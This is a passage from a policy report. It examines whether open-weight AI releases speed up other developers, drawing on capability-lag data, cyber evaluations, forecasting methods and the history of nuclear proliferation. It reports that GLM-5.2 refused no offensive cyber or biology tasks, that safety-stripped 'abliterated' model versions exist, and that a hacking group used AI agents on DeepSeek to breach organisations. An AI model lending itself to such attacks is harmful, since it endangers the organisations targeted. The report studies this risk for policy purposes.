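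Open models may not have lost any ground between AISI's study in July and Epoch's. Epoch's result looks worse for them, but Epoch counted back from October. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. Counting from the end of August, when that delay ended, the same scores give a lag of roughly four to six months, which is within AISI's range.

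SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested GLM-5.2 on cyber and biology tasks and found it "a few months" behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. "A few months" is too vague to compare with AISI's figures, but the biology result is useful because most of the other measurements cover general ability or cyber.

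Kimi K3 did worse on cyber tests than would be expected from its general scores. AISI and CAISI jointly tested it on 41 vulnerabilities from the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The benchmark they used measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

In November Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, tested a DeepSeek model and GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only through a restricted programme, on breaking into two simulated company networks. OpenAI's model completed about 81% of the objectives and DeepSeek's 73%, according to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* ("Almost free Chinese AI models rival the top American ones"), a Romanian summary of reporting by WIRED. The gap was wider in the harder scenario,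 where the attacker had to use one company's network to reach another's. OpenAI's model completed 27 of the 31 objectives there, and DeepSeek's completed 21. AISI's results also show open models further behind on long attacks than on short tasks, so an average over mostly short tasks will tend to understate how far behind they are on long attacks.

### Is the gap narrowing?

The gap between open-weight and closed models narrowed on AISI's cyber tests between 2025 and mid-2026. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier reported, based on other organisations' data, that the gap had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months. Epoch's general estimates show no narrowing. Its average gap rose from three months to four, but the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second over only five months. Measured in points, the newer gap has a 90% interval of 7 to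 11, which includes the old value of about 7. The best reading of Epoch's figures is probably that the gap has not clearly changed.

Raschka's lags for individual releases are uneven:

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The lag halved from R1 to K3.1 Pro, but Llama 3.1 had been almost as close in 2024. The leading Chinese developers have got closer to the closed models since early 2025, while Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was almost six months behind. CAISI, SaferAI and Epoch's cyber study each measured the lag at only one point in time, so none of them can show a trend.

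The cyber lag may also differ from the general lag because some developers deliberately limit their models' hacking abilities. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models, Hy4 and K3.1 Pro, after the Chinese government proposed export limits on such technology. K3.1 Pro has the shortest general lag in Raschka's table, but it could be much further behind closed models at hacking.

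### From published weights to harm

The lag between a closed model and a comparable open-weight one is usually measured to the day the weights are published. Before the open-weight model does any harm, someone also has to get it running, use it for a harmful purpose and succeed. Each of these steps can take from hours to years, and some models never do any harm.

Kimi K3 is an extreme case of a model that is easy to download but hard to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at about half a byte each. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 accelerators, each of which would hold only about 22 gigabytes of the weights, so the recommendation is probably meant for organisations that want to serve many users quickly. Someone willing to accept slower responses could use fewer accelerators, but one desktop computer would still not be enough.

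By contrast, the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 would need about 3.5 gigabytes at half a byte per parameter, so it would fit on an ordinary laptop. Small models like this are less capable, but they also improve. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. At that time, open models of any size lagged by about three months on average. Someone with one good gaming computer might therefore have waited several times as long for that performance as someone with a rack of servers, unless a hosting company offered the larger model.

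*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) distinguishes access to a model's weights from effective use of them. In the paper's model, a user gains a capability when it gets the released model working or finds an adequate substitute, whichever comes first. If a group would need five months to get K3 running but will have a substitute in three, K3's release does not change when the group gains the capability, however short K3's lag behind closed models was.

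#### Cost

Once a model is running, using it can be very cheap. AISI compared prices for the models in its study.

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One 100-million-token attack on a simulated network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $85 | GLM-5.2, $46; DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 |
| A short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6, $15.17 | GLM-5.2, $6.12 |
| A short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5, $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 |

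These are developers' advertised prices for hosted use. Someone who runs the weights on their own machines would pay for hardware and electricity instead. Vals found a similar difference, with an attempt costing $2–3 with DeepSeek and $17–46 with OpenAI's model. But open weights do not guarantee such low prices. GLM-5.2 still cost about half as much as the Claude models on the simulated network, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* expected K3 to cost much more than other open models.

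#### Use

A published model may not be useful to many people. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work", whereas GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic so much money. "No one" is surely an exaggeration. But if they are even roughly right, commercially important use came about a year and a half after R1's release, even though R1 was only 130 days behind on Raschka's index.

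Test scores can also overstate how useful a model is at work. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart report that none of the six reliably met Epoch's standards. They say the closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, while the open-weight models struggled even with those.

Download counts and the existence of modified versions are poor evidence of how much people use a model. Ding and Anderson note that Alibaba's Qwen ranks among the most downloaded open-weight families, but one user may download a model many times, and many downloaders never do much with it. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has an "abliterated" version, but that does not show how many people run these versions or what they use them for.

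#### Documented misuse

The best-documented case is a hacking campaign that the security company CrowdStrike described on 29 October 2026. A China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecommunications companies and American semiconductor and defence organisations, according to The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, which quotes CrowdStrike's report.

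The group used ARTEX, open-source software that gives a language model hacking tools and splits an intrusion into tasks for several AI agents. It ran ARTEX mainly on DeepSeek. CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations after breaking in. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* reports that the company told a news outlet that about 140 organisations had been compromised, including cases where it had only moderate confidence. A CrowdStrike executive said the hackers could issue over 1,500 commands an hour with ARTEX, while a person typically manages up to 40.

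In one intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At the prices in AISI's study, that many tokens would cost roughly $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,200 with Claude Opus. The comparison is crude because the group may have used a different DeepSeek model and a different mix of input and output. Still, it suggests that model costs would hardly have limited the campaign.

It is less clear how much the campaign depended on open weights. The attackers may have downloaded DeepSeek's weights or paid for a hosted service. They also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that, according to ARTEX's documentation, the framework can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If DeepSeek had never published its weights, the group might have run much the same campaign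 with another model, perhaps at greater expense or with a higher risk of losing its account. A human operator also directed the attacks throughout, and a Google threat researcher said there was still no evidence of hacking without human involvement.

Researchers have shown that open models can do serious damage in principle. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes how Epoch used GLM-5.3 to create working attacks, at about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) points out that an attacker would still have to get victims to visit a malicious website.

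In early October, Nathan Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos Preview (it scores 5 points lower on Epoch's cyber index) and that there was little public evidence of much change more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. By 30 October, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and hacks, he still largely held this view but was "nervous about it". Neither the quiet month nor the later incidents are strong evidence of whether releasing the weights was harmful. Attackers need time to adopt new tools, so harm might not have appeared within a month. The later incidents might not be due to open weights, since closed models had also become much better at finding vulnerabilities.

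### Why a short lag does not show a chain

Parallel development can produce a lag of a few months between a closed release and an open one, so the lag alone does not show that the first caused the second.

The lag between open and closed models doesn't show whether closed releases speed up open ones, because the same lag can arise with or without their help. In one hypothetical case, two laboratories' effective computing power (their chips multiplied by the efficiency of their methods) doubles every four months, and the open developer always has half as much as the closed one. The open developer reaches every level of capability exactly four months later, even if it never reads the other's papers or uses its models, so the closed releases make no difference. In a second case, the open developer is also four months behind, but it relies on distillation from the closed models and would be a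 year behind without it. The closed releases then bring each open model forward by eight months.

The closed model used for comparison is not necessarily one that helped in developing the open-weight model. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 on one test, GPT-5.2 on another and two versions of Claude Opus on others. These comparisons show only when closed models reached the same level of performance, and Z.ai may have learned from all of these models or none.

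A very short lag can be evidence that a developer did not build its new model in response to a rival's. The timing argument made by K3's defenders also applies to K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot had only 64 days to respond to Fable 5.1 with a new model.

Lag figures also measure only the time until an open-weight release, while many worries about chain proliferation are about what happens afterward. R1 came out 130 days after the closed model it matched, but that figure doesn't show which developers built something because of R1, or how much later they would have built it otherwise.

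## How expectations of a chain are formed and tested

A government has to decide whether to restrict an AI release before it knows who will follow, so it must rely on somebody's expectation. People base these expectations on how long others took to follow past releases, historical analogies, expert opinion, reports of misuse, and claims by companies with a commercial interest. Researchers can later compare an expectation with what happened, but this is difficult, partly because a forecast can change the outcome.

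### What people base the expectation on

The simplest method is to assume that a past lag will continue. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for about 30 predictions, including how far open-weight models would trail closed ones in 2027. In his notes on the question, which Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* reproduces, he put the delay at about 24 months and described it as fairly consistent since GPT-2. His latest example was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which he thought had matched GPT-4. But the question measures the time between public releases, which in this case was 16 months (March 2023 to July 2024). On Raschka's index, the same Llama model was only 71 days behind a closed one. Two months after Carlini published his questions, DeepSeek released R1, and a Manifold trader pointed out that it roughly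 matched a model OpenAI had released in December. A lag depends on several companies' decisions about spending and publishing, so it can change as soon as one of them changes its plans.

The choice of test can also create a trend. Doubleword's *Prediction*, a post on an AI company's blog, extended a trend line to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On its coding measure, open models' lag behind closed ones fell from 15 months to one or two, but the average lag across all 18 of its measures stayed just under five months throughout. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a closed model released three months earlier.

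Historical analogies have a different weakness because the historical record includes the effects of whatever people did to prevent the feared outcome. Only India built a nuclear arsenal in response to China's 1964 nuclear test, which seems to count against the domino theory. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that this was largely because the United States saw the danger and worked to stop other countries. Counting only the outcome therefore underestimates how far nuclear weapons would have spread without that effort.

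Experts can explain why a trend might change, but they may give too much weight to the mechanism they know best. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* quotes a prediction of "far more divergence ahead" between proprietary and open models, but the gap did not widen as predicted. The reasoning was that nearly all progress in algorithms now happened inside the leading laboratories, which had stopped publishing it. That was a sensible argument about published methods, but it left out developers that would go on publishing, such as DeepSeek, and what rivals could learn from a closed model's outputs.

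Expertise doesn't seem to help much with forecasts of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored 169 people's 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Subject experts did about as well as "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. Forecasters are also often overconfident. In *AI forecasting retrospective*, Carlini (2025) reviewed his readers' answers to questions that had asked for a range they were 90% sure was right. On a question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer could fall inside more than half of them.

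Threat reports describe real events, but they are mostly evidence that attackers used a model. For example, CrowdStrike described a hacking group called Vapor Panda, and iTnews reported that the group's attack software, ARTEX, had spread to another China-linked group. This may not be a chain, because ARTEX is open-source and each group could have downloaded it without the other's help. ARTEX also works with closed models, not only with DeepSeek. A common mistake is to treat every incident involving a released model as an effect of the release. Investigators also report only the attacks they notice, so an increase in reports may partly reflect more investigation.

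Companies that gain from openness or restriction have a reason to present the evidence selectively. They also make claims too vague to test. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, which was giving away its Llama models, said that open-source AI would soon be "unbeatable". The creator of the Manifold market *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* had to define the claim so that people could bet on it. It would count as true if, by the end of 2025, open models filled the leaderboards with closed ones far behind, or if most business spending on running AI models went to open ones. LeCun could be judged nearly right or plainly wrong depending on the definition. Late that year, a trader was surprised to see the price at 1%, because the description also seemed to count open models being more cost-efficient, and he thought they already were.

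Anthropic has the opposite interest when it warns about distillation from its closed models. Either company's claims could be true even though they serve its interests, but an admission against a company's interest deserves more weight. One example is the statement in Microsoft's open letter that the original developer cannot control released weights.

### Comparing actual dates with expected ones

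If a release speeds up other developers, they should reach the same capability sooner than well-informed people expected before the release. Testing this requires an expected date that the release has not influenced.

Ben Cottier tried to reconstruct when experts would have expected a model comparable to GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in May 2020. He made three estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Expected date | Months after GPT-3 | Weight |
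|---|---|---|---|
| Average trend in training computing | June 2022 | 25 | 30% |
| The same trend, if leading models use ten times the average | July 2020 | 2 | 50% |
| One researcher's comment | May 2021 | 12 | 20% |

June 2022 is when the average notable model would have used as much computing as GPT-3. Cottier thought this was probably later than experts really expected, because GPT-3 was one of the most expensive models of its time.

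He arrived at the July 2020 date by finding when the trend would reach a tenth of GPT-3's computing, because models with about ten times the computing of the trend line were common. Google's chatbot Meena, from January 2020, used about 11 times the trend amount, and a translation model from 2014 used about 18 times. He disregarded Google's 2016 translation system, at roughly 345 times the trend, as too extreme to have shaped anyone's expectations.

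The May 2021 date comes from a researcher who had trained large language models and thought GPT-3 had "pushed other labs in this direction about a year earlier". Cottier gave this the least weight because it was one person's offhand remark. The remark is also about GPT-3's effect on other labs rather than what anyone had expected, so using the combined estimate as evidence for such an effect would be partly circular.

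The weighted average is

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 = 10.9,

so GPT-3 arrived about 11 months earlier than expected. Cottier's 90% interval is 5 to 17 months, which is surprisingly narrow, since two of the three estimates (2 and 25 months) fall outside it. Each estimate had a margin of about 10 months either way. Averaging them as if their errors were independent reduces the margin to

10 × √(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²) ≈ 6 months.

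Cottier says the interval should probably be wider because the two trend estimates use the same data. He also applied the 10-month margin from the average-trend estimate to the other two estimates.

Treating the estimates as competing answers, and each weight as the chance that its estimate is right, makes a larger difference. If the errors are normally distributed, the 90% interval then runs from about 6 months later than expected to 31 months earlier. This seems closer to what the evidence supports, because the methods disagree about what people expected and averaging their estimates does not resolve that.

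The central figure also depends on how much more computing leading models are assumed to use than the average. Based on the two trend dates, a tenfold increase in computing took about 23 months. If leading models typically used only about three times the average, the July 2020 estimate would move to the summer of 2021 and the combined figure would rise to almost 17 months. GPT-3 was probably early, but it is unclear by how much.

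Even a precise estimate of how early GPT-3 arrived would not establish that it started a chain of releases. Cottier thinks GPT-3 most likely arrived early because OpenAI was willing to spend more on computing than its rivals were, which explains only GPT-3's own date. To learn whether GPT-3 then led to earlier releases of other models, researchers would also need forecasts, recorded before May 2020, of when those models would be released.

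#### Forecasts that people recorded in advance

Forecasting platforms record expectations at the time, so they don't have to be reconstructed later. On Metaculus, where people submit probabilities and are scored for accuracy, several questions have covered the spread of frontier capability. *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable* (Metaculus, 2023) asked about a downloadable model as good as the original GPT-4. *Will there be a Frontier AI lab in a non-Democracy before 2026?* (PeterWildeford, 2023) asked about spread to new countries. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) asked whether such a model would exist on that date in each of several years.

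| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable GPT-4-level model before 2025 (opened September 2023) | 99% at the end | Yes, July 2024 |
| Frontier laboratory in a non-democracy before 2026 (opened May 2023) | 85% at the end | Yes, September 2023 |
| Frontier open-source model on 1 January 2025 (opened October 2023) | 15% in late December 2024 | Yes |
| Frontier open-source model on 1 January 2026 (opened October 2023) | 25% in late December 2024, 64% in October 2025 | Annulled |

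The 99% is weak evidence of foresight, because forecasters could keep updating until the answer was almost certain. PeterWildeford's question resolved four months into a period of more than two and a half years, but this was not necessarily a surprise, because the 2026 deadline was not a prediction that the event would take that long.

The 15% forecast is more informative. With less than a week to go, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a frontier open-source model on 1 January 2025 at 15%, and the question resolved Yes. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so this forecast scores (1 − 0.15)² = 0.72. Lower is better, and a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. This is only one question, though, and some of the 80 forecasters may have left old predictions in place or read "frontier" differently. By October 2025, the Metaculus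 forecast for 2026 had risen to 64%, so people had evidently changed their minds, but that forecast can't be scored because the question was annulled.

The State of AI Report, an annual review, made a bolder public forecast that did better. It predicted in 2024 that an open alternative to OpenAI's o1 would surpass o1 on a range of reasoning tests within a year, and later judged the prediction correct because of R1. *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* agreed that the forecast came true but considered it an easy one to make.

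Forecasting questions about lags are easy to write badly. Manifold's *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA* was a bet on whether the gap on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, would be 7% or less. Traders noticed that the answer would be yes if the best models of both kinds got nearly everything right, even if the open models were far behind on harder work. Manifold's *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?* had a price of 75% for yes, but one trader argued that the gap had not exceeded eight months since mid-2023. If he is right, there was no one-year gap to begin with, and the price is weak evidence of what traders expect.

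*Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives a 13% chance that an open-weight model will top a major leaderboard on at least a quarter of the days in 2027. It puts the chance of a brief lead at 35–45%. These estimates imply that an open model that takes first place has about a one-in-three chance of holding it for 91 days in total. FutureSearch's reasons are that no open-weight model has ever held first place alone on a broad index and that the typical leader lasts only about seven weeks.

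These forecasts all concern whether or when open models will catch up, so even an accurate one would not show that one release set off others.

### Looking for lineage

To find out whether followers used a release, a researcher can look for parts of it in their models. Modified copies are easy to identify because they have the same architecture and mostly the same weights as the original. Developers often credit shared software, which let Cottier trace Megatron-LM through several later projects. Using a release's outputs leaves weaker traces, as in the dispute over why K3 called itself Claude.

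The time between two releases can rule out the first as the reason the second model was developed. Meta's OPT-175B, an openly documented model of GPT-3's size, took 78 days from the start of the project to a trained model, including 33 days of training. A comparable model that appeared three weeks after a release could not have been started in response to it, although its developer might still have used the released software or data late in the project.

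Two problems remain. The first is that ideas leave few traces. Until OPT-175B came out in May 2022, organisations got models like GPT-3 mainly by developing their own, without access to GPT-3's weights. A search for models built from those weights would have found nothing, even if GPT-3 had led several of those organisations to start. The second is that a follower may use a released model only because it is convenient, as Nvidia may have done with R1's answers, and might have finished just as soon without it.

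### Comparing published and withheld capabilities

If publication causes spread, published capabilities should reach more developers, or reach them sooner, than similar withheld ones. A good comparison would match capabilities by cost, difficulty and commercial value, and count how many organisations had each one after a year or two.

Nobody has a large set of such matches. The closest example in Cottier's research is Gopher, which DeepMind finished in December 2020 and kept private for a year. During that year, Naver in South Korea, AI21 Labs in Israel and Inspur in China announced GPT-3-like models. Keeping Gopher secret clearly did not stop others from reaching a similar level, but this is weak evidence that secrecy has no effect, because OpenAI had already publicly described GPT-3, a similar model.

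Developers' choices about what to withhold also bias the comparison. They may withhold whatever is hardest to copy, because keeping it secret is worth more, and publish what rivals are about to discover anyway. Published capabilities would then spread faster than withheld ones even if publication had no effect on their spread.

Tests of whether one release sets off others must also correct for falling costs. Pilz and colleagues note that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and that two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. At that rate, the cost halves about every seven months. A capability published in 2022 would have spread faster than one withheld in 2020 simply because later developers could afford it more easily.

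Researchers also have to distinguish people with direct access to a model from people who develop one. Cottier added up the core teams behind the GPT-3-like models for which he had estimates and got 73 people. He thought it more than 80% likely that, within six months of OPT-175B's release, Meta had given its weights to more people than that. Counting those recipients as new developers would greatly exaggerate the spread.

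### How much the evidence should change someone's mind

Bayes' rule shows how much a given piece of evidence should matter. In its simplest form,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence under a chain / its probability under parallel development).

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone thinks two explanations are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1: a release has set off a chain, or other developers are advancing in parallel. A rival then releases a comparable model within four months. The probability of this was 0.8 if there was a chain and 0.6 if development was parallel. The odds of a chain therefore rise to 0.8/0.6 = 1.33, or a probability of 57%.

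The rival's appearance should barely change the belief, because it was likely either way. The assumption of 0.6 is plausible in 2026, since Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, whatever its cause. Yet a rival's quick arrival is the sort of event that convinces people there is a chain.

Suppose investigators search the rival's model for parts of the released one. Given that the rival has appeared, the chance of finding them is 0.5 under a chain and 0.1 under parallel development. If the investigators find some, the odds of a chain become 1.33 × 5 = 6.67, and the belief rises to 87%. If they find none, the odds become 1.33 × (0.5/0.9) = 0.74, and the belief drops to 43%, below where it began.

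The lineage evidence is this strong only because the example gives it a probability of just 0.1 under parallel development. If many developers routinely used each other's outputs, 0.3 might be more realistic, and the same discovery would raise belief in a chain to only 69%. Someone arguing for a chain should therefore spend less time pointing to fast followers and more time showing that the traces would be unusual without a chain.

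The 87% figure is also not the final answer because the evidence covers only one link in the chain. Investigators would need similar evidence that the follower's model helped a third developer. The two hypotheses can also both be partly true. A rival that was nearly finished may have used a released tool to save a month, and then it is more useful to estimate the size of the effect than to choose between them.

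### Forecasts that change the outcome

A self-defeating forecast is one that fails because people acted on it. For example, an adviser might warn a government that several developers will soon copy a model, and the government might block its release in response. If nobody copies the model, the adviser may look foolish even though the warning was correct. Miller's account of American policy after 1964 follows this pattern.

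A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. A laboratory that believes a rival will publish soon has less to lose by publishing first. A senior member of OpenAI told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed the GPT-3 paper by some months, and that the wait was nerve-racking because somebody else might publish first. OpenAI held out, but a more anxious company would have published, and its rivals might then have hurried their own work. The startups that told US officials that open distribution was now a competitive strategy were making a similar argument for more releases, which will become true if enough companies accept it.

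These effects make simple track records misleading. When governments heed an adviser's warnings and prevent the predicted events, the warnings look like false alarms, so the predictions are tested fairly only if governments ignore them. A laboratory that races because it expects a race helps to cause one, and can later cite it as proof that the prediction was right.

### Forecasting with and without the intervention

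The remedy is to ask for two forecasts of the same outcome, one assuming the government intervenes and one assuming it does not. Metaculus has a format for this, and its *Introducing Conditional Pairs* calls the condition the "parent" question and the outcome the "child". Two people may agree on how likely each event is but disagree about how the events are connected, and the pair reveals that disagreement.

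For an open-weight release, the parent question might be whether a government blocks publication of model M's weights for a year. The child question might be whether at least two other developers release models that reach a stated score on a named test within that year. Suppose a forecaster gives the child question a 60% chance if the weights are published and 45% if the government blocks them. The forecaster thinks rivals have a good chance of catching up either way, but that blocking the release lowers that chance by 15 percentage points. With only the 60% forecast, the government could not tell whether blocking the release would make a difference.

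After the year ends, the platform scores the forecast whose condition came true and annuls the other, as Metaculus explains. With the Brier score, the results would be as follows.

| What happened | Forecast that counts | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights released, two rivals reached the score | 60% | 0.16 |
| Weights released, fewer than two did | 60% | 0.36 |
| Release blocked, two rivals reached the score | 45% | 0.30 |
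| Release blocked, fewer than two did | 45% | 0.20 |

The adviser whose warning led to a block would no longer lose points for it. If fewer than two rivals reached the score, the platform would judge the 45% forecast and ignore the 60% one.

In Metaculus' conditional pair *AI Wins Coding Competition in 2024?*, 18 forecasters gave a 20% chance of a frontier open-source model whether or not an AI won a coding competition. No AI won, so Metaculus annulled the "if yes" forecast. The "if no" forecast resolved Yes, for a Brier score of 0.64. The identical forecasts imply that the forecasters thought the competition result had no bearing on open models, but with one forecast annulled, the outcome could not show whether they were right.

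The same limitation applies to the pair about model M. Suppose two forecasters both give 60% if the weights come out, but if the government blocks them, one gives 45% and the other 10%. The first thinks a block would lower the probability by 15 points, and the second by 50. If the government allows the release, they get the same score, because only their 60% forecasts can be compared with an outcome. More data from that year would not show which of the other two forecasts was better.

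A pair can also suggest an effect where there is none, because a decision may reveal something about the circumstances. Suppose rivals are either close behind, in which case two of them will reach the score with a probability of 75%, or far behind, with a probability of 25%. Each situation is equally likely, and releasing the weights makes no difference in either. If the government permits release in 80% of the cases where rivals are close (reasoning that a block would be pointless) and 20% of the others, then:

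- with release, the correct forecast is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%;
- with a block, it is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 25% = 35%.

The 30-point difference is entirely due to when the government chooses to act. Metaculus' *EU Regulations on Foundation Models?* also paired an actual policy with an open-model outcome, in this case whether there would be a frontier open-source model in 2028. This pair has the same problem, because the European Union may be more likely to regulate if open models are already spreading quickly. Asking for the forecasts just before the decision, when forecasters know as much as the government does, would reduce the problem. Randomly choosing which of several similar releases must wait would largely remove it and let researchers compare the average outcomes of the two groups, but few governments would leave the release of a model they thought was dangerous to chance.

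Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes using conditional forecasts to trigger regulation. An outside agency would build AI forecasting systems and give them read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every frontier laboratory. Each system would estimate the probability of specific dangerous events over periods of 1 to 12 months if a model is deployed. That access would be valuable for forecasting chains, because it would show how close each rival already was to a release of its own. It would help less with foreign rivals that refused to take part.

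A trigger for blocking deployment also needs a forecast of the risk without deployment. If the risk of a disaster is 5% with deployment and 4.8% without it, blocking the model would reduce the risk by only 0.2 percentage points.

Using forecasts to make decisions also creates an incentive to exaggerate. A forecaster who wants a release blocked can claim that rivals are 95% likely to follow it. If the government believes this and blocks the release, the platform annuls the forecast and the forecaster is not penalized. An opponent of restrictions can do the same by claiming that a block would be useless. A record of earlier scored forecasts offers some protection, as long as the forecaster cares about maintaining it.

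## Nuclear dominoes and American policy after 1964

China tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964. American officials had to judge which countries would follow and whether pressure from Washington could stop them, without forecasts that had been scored for accuracy. Within four years the United States had given up a plan to share control of nuclear weapons with its European allies and had negotiated a treaty against their spread to any more countries, friendly or not. Many of the officials' memos, minutes and intelligence estimates are now public, so historians can check whether the policy changed because officials expected one country's bomb to lead to others.

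Nicholas Miller thinks they did. His *Stopping the Bomb* (2018) is about where American policy against the spread of nuclear weapons came from and how well it worked. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) contains four reviews of the book and Miller's reply.

### Miller's six mechanisms

Miller, as quoted by Saunders and colleagues, says domino effects occur when "proliferation in one state increases the probability of proliferation in other states". By this definition, if China's bomb made an Indian bomb more likely, that was a domino effect even if India's bomb then influenced no other country. Chain proliferation requires the effect to continue. Because Miller's definition is about probability, a country that moved towards a bomb and then stopped can still be evidence of a domino effect.

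Miller's theory allows for six mechanisms, and several can operate at once.

| Mechanism | Why one country's bomb makes another more likely | Example from the 1960s |
|---|---|---|
| Security | A rival wants its own bomb for protection | India, facing China |
| Prestige | Others want the same status | An American committee's view that many people now saw the bomb as the mark of a world leader |
| Domestic politics | People who already wanted a bomb gain influence at home | The debate in India soon after China's test |
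| Supply | The new nuclear power helps others build one | American worries in 1965 that China might help Indonesia |
| Political viability | The penalties start to look bearable | A 1966 forecast that Indian or Israeli weapons would weaken restraint in countries such as Sweden |
| Perceived feasibility | Countries with similar resources conclude that they could do it too | China, which was much poorer than the earlier nuclear powers |

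Miller expects an open test to have the largest effect, because a country that acquires the bomb secretly, as Israel did, leaves others unsure what it has and keeps the subject out of politics. He argues that the British and French tests caused less alarm than China's for two reasons. Britain and France were strong industrial powers, so their success did not suggest that a poor country could do the same. Their main enemy, the Soviet Union, also already had the bomb, while several of China's rivals did not.

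### Why a fear of dominoes favours universal control

Miller assumes that the United States wants to protect its position in the world. His argument then runs as follows:

1. A hostile country's bomb clearly harms the United States, and pressing that country to stop does not put a friendship at risk.
2. An ally's bomb has mixed effects. It makes the ally more independent and could draw the United States into a nuclear war, but it also helps deter a shared enemy and frees American forces for use elsewhere. A bomb in an unaligned country such as India, which was also China's rival, has mixed effects too.
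3. Stopping a friendly country is costly. Threats damage the relationship, and reassurance may require a promise to fight on that country's behalf.
4. If one country's bomb does not affect the others, the United States should therefore decide case by case.
5. If one country's bomb makes others more likely, an exception for a friend can eventually put a bomb in hostile hands, so the United States should oppose them all.

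An official could think a chain of proliferation fairly unlikely and still oppose letting any ally build a bomb. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an ally's bomb would benefit the United States by 10 units, including the value of avoiding a quarrel, and that a hostile country's bomb would harm it by 200. Making an exception for the ally is then worthwhile only if it raises the hostile country's chance of getting a bomb by less than 10/200, or 5 percentage points. If several such countries might follow, the increases in their chances must add up to less than 5 points.

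Miller also includes the condition that universal control must have a reasonable chance of working. This matters because an official who expected a chain of proliferation but thought nobody could stop it would have no reason to quarrel with allies over it.

### What officials expected and did before China's test

President Dwight Eisenhower, who held office from 1953 to 1961, judged the spread of nuclear weapons case by case. In October 1957 Treasury officials suggested threatening to cut military aid to France if it kept working on a bomb. Eisenhower called this "a very grave mistake" that would sacrifice what the United States had built in NATO. In July 1959 he told his National Security Council that he could imagine nothing worse than Israel and Egypt having nuclear weapons, but he was open to giving nuclear information to NATO allies, including West Germany. The next month his government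 changed its security policy to let the president give selected allies nuclear information, materials or weapons.

One of these measures, a 1958 law, may have encouraged the spread of nuclear weapons. It let the president help another country's weapons programme if that country had already made "substantial progress". The strategist Albert Wohlstetter pointed out in 1961 that this seemed to give other allies an incentive to develop a nuclear capability to qualify for help.

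Intelligence forecasts from the period were mostly restrained. The most authoritative were the National Intelligence Estimates, which represent the joint view of the American intelligence agencies.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| May 1957 (a CIA memo) | If France builds weapons on its own, West Germany will almost certainly follow |
| June 1957 | A Swedish bomb would not necessarily start immediate programmes elsewhere in Western Europe |
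| July 1958 | French or German weapons would put strong pressure on Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands to join in |
| September 1960 | West Germany, Sweden, Japan and India could start programmes but probably will not for several years |
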